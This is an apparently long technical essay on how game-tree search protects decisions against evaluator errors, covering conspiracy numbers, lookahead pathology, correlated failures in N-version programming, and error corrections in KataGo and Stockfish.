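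Counting strategies therefore understates the protection that averaging gives. The minimum number of wrong leaves is still meaningful, but it now depends on how large each error can be. If the evaluator's errors never exceeded 0.3, no number of them could bring this average below the threshold.

### Searching for disjoint strategies

If disjoint strategies determine the error, a program can look for them directly. Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues (1995) introduced an algorithm that does this, Controlled Conspiracy Number Search. McAllester's procedure selects one leaf at a time, whereas theirs starts at the root with a required number of disjoint strategies and passes that requirement down the tree as targets.

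The recursion determines how a target divides. Suppose the program needs two disjoint strategies to prove that a move is worth at least *t*. At its own turns, it can look for one strategy through each of two moves, or for two through the same move. At the opponent's turns, every reply needs the full two. The search expands a leaf to see whether the leaf can meet its target, and sets new targets if it can't. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a node's target specifies the goal of examining it.

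To protect its choice at the root, the program needs several disjoint strategies that prove the lower bound on the best move, and several disjoint strategies for the opponent that prove an upper bound on each rival move. The search must also reach a set minimum depth, since otherwise shallow lines could meet these requirements.

The worked tree meets a demand for two on both sides at the threshold of 0.5. Two disjoint strategies prove that A is worth at least 0.5. The opponent also has two separate replies to B, worth 0.4 and 0.3, either of which proves that B is worth less than 0.5. If both bounds are right and the errors are independent, errors push A's computed value below 0.5 with probability 0.0026 and raise B's to 0.5 or more with probability 0.0024. The program can choose wrongly only if at least one of these happens, so the chance of a wrong choice is at most 0.005.

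Lorenz and colleagues reported that the algorithm was stronger than alpha-beta on a recognised set of tactical chess positions. Ulysses CCN, a chess program that used the algorithm, also played a full computer tournament, with results they called creditable. They expected the algorithm to suit parallel computers because each selection step picks a set of leaves that many processors can work on at once.

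Lorenz then built P.ConNerS, short for "Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search". According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it was designed to guarantee that its result would stay the same if any one leaf value changed, which means a decision count of at least 2. With independent errors, raising the count from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of a wrong choice from the order of *e* to the order of *e*². This is the largest reduction available from a single step, and it takes the least search. The wiki compares the method to a global arrangement of many singular extensions.

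In 2000 the chess program P.ConNerS won the tenth Grandmaster Tournament in Lippstadt, Germany. Lorenz (2002), in *Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search*, described it as the first program to win a high-ranked grandmaster tournament. He also reported a speedup of about 50 on 159 processors, which are hard to keep busy when the search tree is irregular.

The victory shows that a search built around disjoint strategies can play at grandmaster level. It is weaker evidence that the disjoint strategies were the reason for the win, because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov three years earlier with a conventional search on powerful hardware. Results against other programs are a fairer comparison, and they are mixed. P.ConNerS won an annual computer championship in Paderborn in 1999, but according to the ICGA's *P.ConNerS* page, it scored only 3 points from 7 games in that year's world championship,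 in a field of 30. According to the same page, the program evaluated its leaves with small alpha-beta searches two moves deep.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Beal, Nau and Pearl had also studied independent errors, some twenty years before Lorenz and Monien. They concluded, more pessimistically, that under this assumption looking further ahead can make a program choose worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology.

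In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau studied an infinite family of games without draws. In each game, a winning player always has *m* moves that keep the win and *n* moves that lose it, while a losing player has only losing moves. The evaluator's errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. Nau proved that for almost any such distribution, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of choosing a correct move tends to *m*/(*m* + *n*) as the search gets deeper, which is the same as choosing at random. This happens because the search values converge, so all the moves eventually look equally good and the program has to guess.

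The two theories agree on the simplest of these games, where there is one right move and one wrong move. The program never has a second good move, so only one strategy proves a win, however deep the search goes. Lorenz and Monien's theorem implies that searching is not useful there, and Nau's graph for five evaluators shows the chance of a correct decision falling towards one half.

The theories seem to conflict when there are more right moves. In the game with two right moves and two wrong ones, the number of disjoint strategies that prove a win doubles with every two moves of search, so failure should quickly become unlikely. The table gives the calculated chance that the search mistakes a won position for a lost one at two error rates.

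| Search depth in moves | Disjoint strategies | Error with 5% wrong leaves | Error with 10% wrong leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.0044 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.00030 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.0000014 | 0.80 |

The trees and the counts are the same in both columns, but the search nearly eliminates error in one and makes it far worse in the other. The search starts to make error worse at an error rate of about 8%. Above that rate, the number of ways to fail grows too fast for the rising count to offset. At a depth of ten moves, a false result needs 32 wrong leaves, but about 2 × 10³⁷ different sets of 32 leaves would produce one.

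Both theorems are correct, but they hold different things fixed. Lorenz and Monien fix the tree and let leaf errors become rare, so the exponent eventually dominates. Nau fixes the error rate and lets the tree grow, so the number of failing sets may dominate instead. A high count makes failure unlikely only when the leaf error rate is below a limit that depends on the shape of the tree. In a game with 30 moves in every position, the limit is about 0.1% if two of the moves keep a win and about 4% if ten do.

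### Why chess programs escape

Programs that play chess and checkers do improve with deeper search, so something in those games must offset the pathology. Nau's explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to be similar in strength. This also fits the theory of disjoint strategies, because if a good position usually leads to several other good positions, the program has several good moves, and each of them adds to the count.

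Chess does not always offer such a choice. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) measured the critical rate, the share of alternatives to the best move that change who is winning. They used deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish as a stand-in for the true result, on several samples of about 20,000 positions each. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions. For a player with 31 legal moves, that leaves at most two alternatives that preserve the result, so the count can hardly grow at that point.

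These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the researchers ignored draws and looked only at the sign of Stockfish's score, which a trivial slip can change in a nearly level position. They also found that later in the game the critical rates clustered below 0.1 and above 0.9. A chess program therefore meets some positions where almost any move will do and others where almost none will. Its count may be high in the first kind and close to 1 in the second.

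Pearl offered another explanation. He calculated that to avoid pathology, an evaluator's error has to fall by more than half with each further level of search, and few evaluators achieve this. But real games also contain traps, which are sudden endings in the middle of the tree with exact values. Deeper searches find more traps, which improves the average accuracy of the leaves.

Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested Pearl's idea on board splitting, a game Pearl had devised. Players take turns cutting up a board of randomly placed 1s and 0s and discarding all but one piece, and the last square decides the winner. One evaluator counted the 1s. The other also recognised certain forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s. Abramson played 100 random games for each search depth and board size. Wherever the simple evaluator produced pathology, the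 one that recognised forced wins did not. On one board small enough for the simple evaluator not to produce pathology, a player searching ten levels of a twelve-level tree won 66 games with it and 90 with the better one.

The samples are small and cover a single artificial game, but the result matches the theory of disjoint strategies. A leaf with an exact value cannot be a conspirator, so evaluation errors cannot affect a strategy that ends in recognised wins.

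### Averages and error estimates

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can suffer from pathology even when every leaf value is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for games in which every move but one throws away a win. If the setting that controls how widely MCTS explores is high enough, the search spreads evenly over all moves. Deep in the tree, won positions become about equally common after right and wrong moves, so the averages no longer distinguish between them. The proof needs a setting above 8,000 for a search of 1,000 positions, while values near 1 are usual, but in their experiments pathology often appeared at much lower settings than the proof requires. Minimax chooses a wrong move only if some leaf values are wrong, but a program that averages can lose this guarantee.

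Another remedy is to track errors during the search. Wilson and colleagues proposed error minimizing minimax, which estimates the chance of error for both a position's own evaluation and the value that the search has backed up to it. When the two values disagree, the method keeps the one less likely to be wrong. In their example, each evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, and the opponent has two replies that both look winning for the program. The backed-up value is wrong if either reply's evaluation is, which gives a 19% chance of error, so the method keeps the position's own evaluation. Doing this throughout a small tree cuts the error at the root from 17.3% to 9.1%.

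They tested the method on 10,000 random board-splitting games, using an evaluator that made independent errors at a rate of 10%. It was the only one of three methods whose decisions did not get worse with depth. With a more natural evaluator, which compared the numbers of winning and losing squares, a method that multiplies probabilities did slightly better. Althöfer (1988) outlined a proof that the generalised ways of backing up values then in use correct errors no better than minimax. The gains in these tests are hard to reconcile with his result unless it concerns only the limit of rare errors.

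Error minimizing minimax also takes more computation than alpha-beta, because it cannot prune and has to search the whole tree. Wilson and colleagues identified a more basic weakness. The method multiplies error rates as though mistakes were independent, but a natural evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it too.

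## Third view: evaluations from one network can fail as one

Wilson and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to programs like AlphaZero and KataGo, in which one network evaluates every unfinished leaf. If some feature of a position causes the network to evaluate it wrongly, the same error may occur at every leaf with that feature. Leaves in one tree resemble each other because they all descend from the same root, so twenty favourable estimates could be no stronger evidence than one.

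Software engineers argued over the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to one specification without talking to each other, every program runs on each input, and the majority answer is used. The technique looks very reliable if the programs fail independently, because their failure rates multiply, as leaf errors do in Lorenz and Monien's model.

### A chance of error that varies with the input

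Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when the teams work independently but some inputs are harder than others. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on the input *x*, if someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write. For a fixed input, the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the next, so *k* programs all fail with probability *e*(*x*)^*k*. Over many inputs, the chance that all *k* fail together is the average of this quantity:

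E[*e*(*x*)^*k*] ≥ (E[*e*(*x*)])^*k*

Here E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The right-hand side is the value under independence. The left-hand side is larger whenever *e*(*x*) varies, because hard inputs raise an average of high powers far more than easy inputs lower it. For two programs, the two sides differ by exactly the variance of *e*(*x*).

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25. Although neither coin affects the other, they agree slightly more often than independent coins would because they share a condition.

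The gap grows quickly when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of their calculations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even on the hardest inputs only one program in ten fails. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen.

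In another of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, adding programs stops helping. On any input where more than half of all programs fail, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely. The vote's failure rate therefore cannot fall below the share of such inputs, which is 5 in a million in their example. They invented these distributions because nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies across the inputs of a real program.

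### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that takes simulated radar data, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Every program got a different set of cases, because a common set could have filtered out common faults.

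Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases with two or more failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

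The shared faults came from the problem rather than from contact between the students. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities. Every program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake, and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

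Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It had concluded only that real systems might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts.

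Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 coincident failures, where independence predicts 115. Many of the programs made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, but could not remove the failures that several programs shared. The worst trio and the trio at the 95th percentile each failed on 419 cases.

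In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of a single network. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among three or five programs. The votes achieved about 44% of the gain that independent failures would allow, but only about 25% when one model had written all the programs. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

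However, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) analysed more than six thousand programs that people had written for one fairly simple specification. They report that the chance of error was much the same across inputs, so voting would reduce errors nearly as much as if the programs failed independently. Variation in difficulty should therefore be measured in each case, because Eckhardt and Lee's inequality gives only the direction of its effect.

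### The worked tree with a blind spot

The model needs adapting for game trees because N-version programming runs many programs on one input, while a search runs one evaluator on many leaves, each a different position. Let *x* now be the root position, and let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the evaluator misjudges a leaf in the tree below it. Suppose that leaf errors are independent within any one tree, but that *e*(*x*) varies between root positions.

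In the tree from the previous sections, move A is good, the program has three good answers to the reply A1 and two to A2, and each leaf is wrong with probability 0.05. Independence then gives a probability of 0.0026 that errors make the program rate A below the threshold of 0.5. Now suppose that one root position in a hundred lies in a blind spot, where the evaluator misjudges every leaf, and that the error chance everywhere else is 0.0404. The average is still 0.05:

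0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0404 ≈ 0.05

Anyone who measured the evaluator's accuracy on random leaves would see no difference. But the program now wrongly rejects A with probability

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (0.0404² + 0.0404³ − 0.0404⁵) ≈ 0.0117

which is between four and five times as often. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real program.

Adding disjoint strategies barely helps. The table shows the chance that *k* leaves all fail together, which breaks *k* disjoint strategies when only one set of *k* leaves can do so. The last column gives the effective number of independent evaluations, meaning how many independent leaves, each with an error chance of 0.05, would give the same protection. It equals the logarithm of the failure chance divided by the logarithm of 0.05.

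| Leaves that must fail together | Chance if errors are independent | Chance with the blind spot | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0116 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0100 | 1.54 |

Twenty disjoint strategies therefore protect the program about as well as one and a half independent ones would. Adding more cannot bring the failure rate below 0.01, the share of positions in the blind spot.

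Improving the evaluator outside the blind spot doesn't help much either. If its error chance there fell tenfold, to 0.00404, the program would still wrongly reject A with probability 0.0100. With independent errors, a tenfold improvement cut the chance of wrongly rejecting A about a hundredfold. Shrinking the blind spot would lower the failure rate only in proportion, so halving the blind spot would roughly halve the rate.

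The floor appears because the evaluator misjudges every leaf in the blind spot. If it misjudged only half of them, twenty good answers to a single reply would all be misjudged about once in a million tries, and the count would recover most of its usefulness. On its own turn, the program needs only one of its good moves to look good, which is much easier than needing most of them to.

In a deep tree, though, a much milder blind spot is enough to make a search fail, because the opponent also has many replies to try. In Nau's game with two right moves and two wrong ones at each turn, a search ten moves deep mistook a won position for a lost one with probability 0.0000014 if 5% of leaves were wrong, and 0.80 if 10% were. Suppose the leaf error rate is 5% for 99% of positions and 10% for the rest. The average rate is 5.05%, but the search fails on about 0.8% of positions, thousands of times as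 often as it would with the average rate everywhere. This happens even though the won positions still have 32 disjoint strategies and the evaluator is right about 90% of leaves in its worst region. For a deep search, a region therefore counts as a blind spot once its error rate passes a limit set by the shape of the tree, about 8% in this game.

A low measured error rate cannot rule out any of this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, because the testing would take too long. For example, nobody could confirm the table's figure of 10⁻²⁶ by playing games, so all the confidence in it comes from assuming independence.

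### An adversary that chooses the position

Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs that a system receives in normal use. An opponent in a game can influence which positions arise, so the average should be over the positions that this opponent brings about. If it reaches the blind spot in a tenth of its games instead of a hundredth, the program wrongly rejects A with probability about 0.10. If it gets there half the time, the probability is about 0.50, and it hardly matters whether two disjoint strategies support A or twenty.

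If an opponent can always reach the position where the network is most likely to fail, the chance that *k* leaves fail together is no longer an average over positions. It is the largest value of *e*(*x*)^*k* over all positions the opponent can reach. In the illustration, this is 1 for every *k*, so a higher conspiracy number gives no extra protection. Against ordinary opponents, the same program would go wrong in about one in 86 such positions, and its owner might reasonably be satisfied with it.

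Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe a version of this objection as the main reason people distrust redundancy against attackers. Whoever can defeat one copy of a defence, the objection goes, will have no trouble defeating a second. They still consider probability useful, because the attacker is unsure about the system and the defender is unsure about the attacker. The worst case is the right figure only for an adversary that knows where the blind spot is and can always reach it. For a less capable adversary, the right figure lies somewhere between the worst case and the ordinary average.

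They also note that the discovery of a security hole changes the pattern of attacks, because intruders may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. A blind spot is similar, because an opponent that finds a class of positions the evaluator misjudges can win by many routes, whereas one that beats a program through an unlucky combination of scattered errors can win again only by repeating the game almost move for move.

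### Leaves, causes and effort

To say that an adversary must "corrupt" twenty evaluations can mean three things, each with its own cost:

- the number of leaves whose values are wrong;
- the number of separate causes that make them wrong, such as flaws in the evaluator;
- the effort it takes to bring about a position where those causes apply.

The conspiracy number and the decision count measure only the number of leaves, and errors at those leaves can have far fewer causes. In the worked tree, errors must affect at least two leaves to bring A below 0.5. The adversary needs two flaws if the evaluator misjudges the two leaves after A2 for different reasons, but only one if the evaluator misreads a feature that both leaves share.

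The transpositions described earlier are a small case of this problem, since one misjudged position spoils several leaves. A blind spot also spoils several leaves, but their positions differ, so a program cannot detect the duplication by comparing boards. Given a list of which flaw affects which leaves, a program could search for the smallest number of flaws that spoil every strategy, but such a list would already identify the program's blind spots.

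Effort is another separate quantity, and engineers measure it separately in other systems. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and acts on any reading that two of them agree on. An attacker who wants to feed it false readings has to break two channels. Gashi and colleagues measured the attacker's effort by the number of keys the attacker must try. If the three channels use different keys, the attacker has to find two keys, which can substantially increase the effort required. Different keys do little good, however, if the encryption has a serious flaw that the attacker knows about, because the attacker still has to break two channels but can use the same flaw to break both with little effort.

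For a game, a crude measure of effort is the average number of random positions an adversary would have to try before one made the program reject a good move. The table gives all three measures for the illustration.

| Case | Wrong leaves needed | Causes needed | Random positions to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A, independent errors | 2 | 2 | about 380 |
| Move A, with the blind spot | 2 | 1 | about 86 |
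| Twenty strategies, independent errors | 20 | 20 | about 10²⁶ |
| Twenty strategies, with the blind spot | 20 | 1 | about 100 |

The first view's guarantee holds in every row. A false verdict against twenty disjoint strategies takes at least twenty wrong leaves, and the evaluator produces them in the blind spot because it misjudges every leaf there. But the guarantee doesn't imply that an attack is twenty times as hard, or practically impossible. That inference assumes that each additional wrong leaf takes the adversary extra effort. This is true when the errors are independent, and the effort then rises steeply with the number of leaves. When one flaw produces all the errors, the additional wrong leaves take no extra effort.

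### What the sceptic still has to prove

The argument above holds only if the evaluator has blind spots that make it wrong about a high share of the leaves below a single root position, which the illustration assumed. Captures and exchanges may change the board within a few moves, so leaves in one tree can differ a good deal, and an evaluator that is wrong about the root may be right about many of them. If so, searching would take the program out of the blind spot. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no comparable way to avoid an error, because they all received the same input.

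The errors would also have to differ between moves. In the worked tree, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3. If a flaw lowered all eight leaves by 0.25, A would be worth 0.45 and B 0.05. The program would underestimate its position but still play A. If the flaw lowered only the two leaves after A2, by 0.45 each, A would drop to 0.25 and the program would switch to B. So perfectly correlated errors can be harmless, because they cancel when the program compares its moves. A flaw is dangerous when it affects positions after one move but not after another, for example when the network misjudges a formation that only one of the moves allows.

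Finally, an opponent would have to be able to reach such positions against a program that is trying to win. The program makes half the moves, and it may avoid the blind spot unknowingly because other lines look better. An opponent that plays badly to get there also risks losing first. If blind spots exist but opponents cannot steer towards them, the failure rate will be at least the share of ordinary games in which blind spots occur, and that share may be small enough to accept.

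## Whether one evaluator's errors coincide within a search tree

If one flaw in the evaluator causes errors at many leaves of the same tree, a high conspiracy number gives little protection. Measuring how often this happens doesn't require an adversary, because evaluators also make mistakes in ordinary games.

The leaves of one search tree resemble each other. A Go move adds one stone, so a leaf ten moves below the root has the root's stones plus ten new ones, less any captures. In chess, the pawn structure often changes little in ten moves. If the evaluator misevaluates some feature of the root position, that feature will probably still be on the board at many of the leaves.

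### Similar values and similar errors

The leaves resemble each other, so their true values tend to be similar, and the evaluator's errors may be too. Studies of minimax have mostly looked at the true values and found the resemblance helpful. Luštrek's (2007) Slovene doctoral thesis on lookahead pathology, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, shows that minimax narrows the range of values as it works up a tree. The largest of thirty unrelated values is nearly always high, so after a few levels most positions have similar values. If the evaluator has few possible scores, the search ends up with something close to win-or-loss estimates, which are prone to pathology. The range narrows faster when each position has many moves, and more slowly when nearby positions have strongly dependent values.

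Luštrek also explains why minimax usually reduces error, and this explanation depends on the errors themselves. The reduction comes from the interaction between the estimates of sibling positions. Suppose two moves are really worth 0.7 and 0.6, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The larger estimate then has a root-mean-square error of 0.089, because the second move limits how far the maximum falls when the program underrates the first. Deeper searches repeat this reduction. But if both estimates contain the same error, the maximum contains it too, and searching does not reduce it.

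An error common to both moves cancels out when the program compares them, so the risk of a wrong choice depends on which leaves share an error. Suppose the program takes a plain average of 100 leaves under each move, with the same true values and the same accuracy at each leaf.

| How the leaf errors arise | Chance of choosing the worse move |
|---|---|
| Independently at every leaf | less than 1 in 10¹² |
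| One error for all leaves after a move, separate for each move | 24% |
| One error for the whole tree | 0 |

### How KataGo corrects repeated errors

Some strong programs have a correction for errors that repeat within a search. KataGo's documentation describes one, subtree value bias correction, which its developers discovered in 2020. The network may persistently rate a certain sequence of moves as promising although deeper search shows that it fails. The sequence can come up in many branches, and an ordinary search has to discover the failure again in each one. KataGo carries over what it has learned in four steps:

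1. Once a position has children in the tree, KataGo computes its observed error, which is the network's value for the position minus the average value of the children, weighted by visits.
2. It sorts positions into groups. Two positions belong together if the same player made the last move, the last two moves were on the same points, and the 5 × 5 area around the last move looks the same, including which stones the opponent could capture next. Any recapture that the rules forbid must also be the same.
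3. It averages the observed errors in each group. The weight of each position is the number of visits to its children raised to the power 0.8.
4. It subtracts 0.35 times this average from the network's value for positions in the group, including new leaves.

Suppose the network rates a position at 0.30, but 1,000 visits to its children average −0.10, so the observed error is 0.40. Another position in the group has an observed error of 0.10 after 32 visits. Their weights are about 251 and 16, so the weighted average error is 0.38 and the correction is 0.13. If the network rates a new leaf in the group at 0.25, the search uses 0.12 instead.

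KataGo's developers report that the correction gains 30 to 60 Elo points, so the corrected program would score about 54% to 59% against the uncorrected one. This is good evidence that errors repeat, because an average of unrelated errors would be mostly noise. Older Go programs instead shared estimates of a move's value between branches, which no longer helps. The documentation suggests that changes elsewhere on the board alter the value of a local tactic, while the network's error about the tactic may stay much the same.

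KataGo's network also learns to predict how far its own value will be from the search results of the next few turns, and the search gives less weight to leaves with a large predicted error. According to the developers, the prediction is low in calm positions and rises sharply when a fight breaks out. The chance of a mistake therefore varies with the position, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and predictably enough for a network to learn it. Weighting leaves this way, together with a change to how widely the search explores, made the version released in June 2021 about 75 Elo stronger than the one before, or about 50 if the older version's settings were also tuned well.

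### Stockfish's correction history

Stockfish makes a similar correction using pawn structure, an idea its programmers took from another engine, Caissa. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* reproduces their description of the change. For each pawn structure, Stockfish records how far search results have come out above or below the evaluator's value, giving more weight to deeper searches. When the same structure comes up again, Stockfish shifts the evaluator's value accordingly, by at most 32 of its internal units. An engine author on the chess site Lichess explains the method by saying that evaluators often misjudge positions with similar features by about the same amount.

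Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Stockfish's programmers let processor threads share these records, so that one thread can use corrections another has learned. The table gives the results of test matches against the previous version, with Elo gains calculated from the wins and losses.

| Change | Games | Wins | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
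| Correction by pawn structure, fast games | 128,672 | 32,757 | 32,299 | 1.2 |
| Correction by pawn structure, slower games | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 1.6 |
| Sharing between 64 threads | 15,504 | 4,045 | 3,826 | 4.9 |
| Sharing between 256 threads | 7,124 | 1,910 | 1,678 | 11.3 |

The testers stop a match once the evidence passes a preset bound, so these gains are probably slight overestimates. The first two gains are small in any case. Perhaps the evaluator makes few errors that depend on pawn structure, or perhaps the correction is too cautious to remove them. Match results cannot distinguish these explanations.

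Stockfish's programmers have also tried other features. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, added separate records for major pieces (rooks and queens), minor pieces (bishops and knights), and everything except pawns. Four months later, Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed the record for major pieces and slightly increased the weight of the others. So not every feature that positions share is a useful guide to their shared errors. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, used the records to decide when Stockfish may safely skip a branch, which gained about 0.7 Elo over 545,504 games. In August 2026, Paprzycki (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*, changed how the program loads the records from memory.

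KataGo and Stockfish both measure an error by comparing a position's value with the result of searching below it. If the evaluator misjudged a position and all its descendants by the same amount, there would be no difference to correct. The gains from correction therefore suggest that errors recur in similar positions in different branches, but shrink further down each line. That is bad for the conspiracy number, because the program has not searched below the leaves. Neither method can detect an error that persists all the way down a line, as in a severe blind spot.

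### Fortresses

In some chess positions the error does persist. In a fortress, the side with less material sets up a defence that the other side cannot break. An evaluator that relies on material may rate the position as nearly won for the side with more material. Since neither side can make progress, later positions have the same material and much the same rating, so nearly all the leaves of a search twenty moves deep are wrong in the same direction.

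Suppose a program has to choose between a fortress in which it is a rook ahead and a smaller advantage that really wins. It may choose the fortress, and its decision count may be high because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces in many ways without losing anything. Each way can supply another strategy that seems to prove the advantage, but the leaf values in all these strategies are wrong for the same reason.

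Stockfish's programmers have tried to deal with blockades, a related problem in which the program shuffles its pieces without making progress. Chess allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Next Chess Move's *Improve play for closed positions* describes a change that shrinks Stockfish's evaluation as the count of such moves rises. Shuffling then looks worse than advancing a pawn to open the position, so the search examines the pawn moves sooner. The change also gives the attacking side a small bonus for keeping its pawns. In effect, it makes a constant error shrink along the line, which gives the search some chance of detecting the error.

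### Nim and parity

In the game of Nim, an evaluator can be wrong about nearly every leaf for a reason mathematicians understand exactly. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the player to move wins by taking the whole heap of 9, which makes every column even.

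Parity, whether a number is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. Zhou and Riis (2022) explain in *Impartial Games* that hiding a small part of a Nim position can leave no correlation between the visible part and the result. In chess or Go, part of the board usually still indicates who is ahead.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, holding 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. They checked whether the value head gave positive values to won positions and negative values to lost ones. It was right about 90% of the time with five heaps, over 60% with six, and about half the time with seven, which is no better than guessing. From the starting position with seven heaps, the program did not find a winning move in more than four million search steps.

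The third view requires a network that confidently overrates the leaves after a bad move, and the seven-heap network does not do this. It gives nearly every position a value close to zero, and this single cause makes it underrate won positions and overrate lost ones. A decision count could still be high in such a tree, because it counts the leaves that must change, however small the changes.

Another failure came from the policy head. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy head gave a probability of 97.4% to the losing move of taking eight. The value head rated that losing move correctly, at −0.99, but MCTS explores a move in proportion to its policy probability, and the winning move's probability was tiny. The winning move received one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of four million. More accurate leaf values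 would have helped little, because the search rarely reached the leaves that mattered.

To find the cause, Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments with five heaps. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables. The table of move probabilities was about twice as accurate as the policy head, but the table of values did no better than the value head. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the same kind of network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

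Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved a related limit for networks with a fixed number of layers, whose weights and thresholds lie on a bounded grid that does not change with board size. However large the board, a limited number of active inputs is enough to switch on any unit, so each unit can detect only small patterns. Parity depends on every input, and no network in this class can play Nim perfectly from a single position on boards of every size. The restriction is severe, because ordinary networks can have weights and thresholds outside the grid, and the theorem does not apply to them.

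Riis also described ways round the limit. For example, if the network also sees the previous position, and that position was lost for the player to move, the network needs only the difference between the two positions to find a winning reply. In an experiment with twenty heaps and a million training examples, a network that saw both positions learned to do this, while one that saw only the current position had low accuracy.

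Small networks can represent the rule without this help. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), the researchers set a network's weights directly, and it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions in a three-heap game. The difficulty on small boards is therefore in learning the rule. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports that AlphaZero-style training produced strong but imperfect play in Connect Four and in Chomp, another game with a mathematical solution. Showing the network earlier positions was not enough to make its play perfect on rectangular Chomp boards. Adding hints from a perfect player during training produced perfect full games on one board size.

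Kong and colleagues also point out that the network's errors affect the search results it learns from next. Self-play can therefore reinforce a mistake the network already makes.

### Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, but an evaluator that gives different values to two equivalent positions must be wrong about at least one of them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, after searches of 400 nodes. Leela's values run from −1 to +1.

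| Change to the position | Positions | Value differs by more than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

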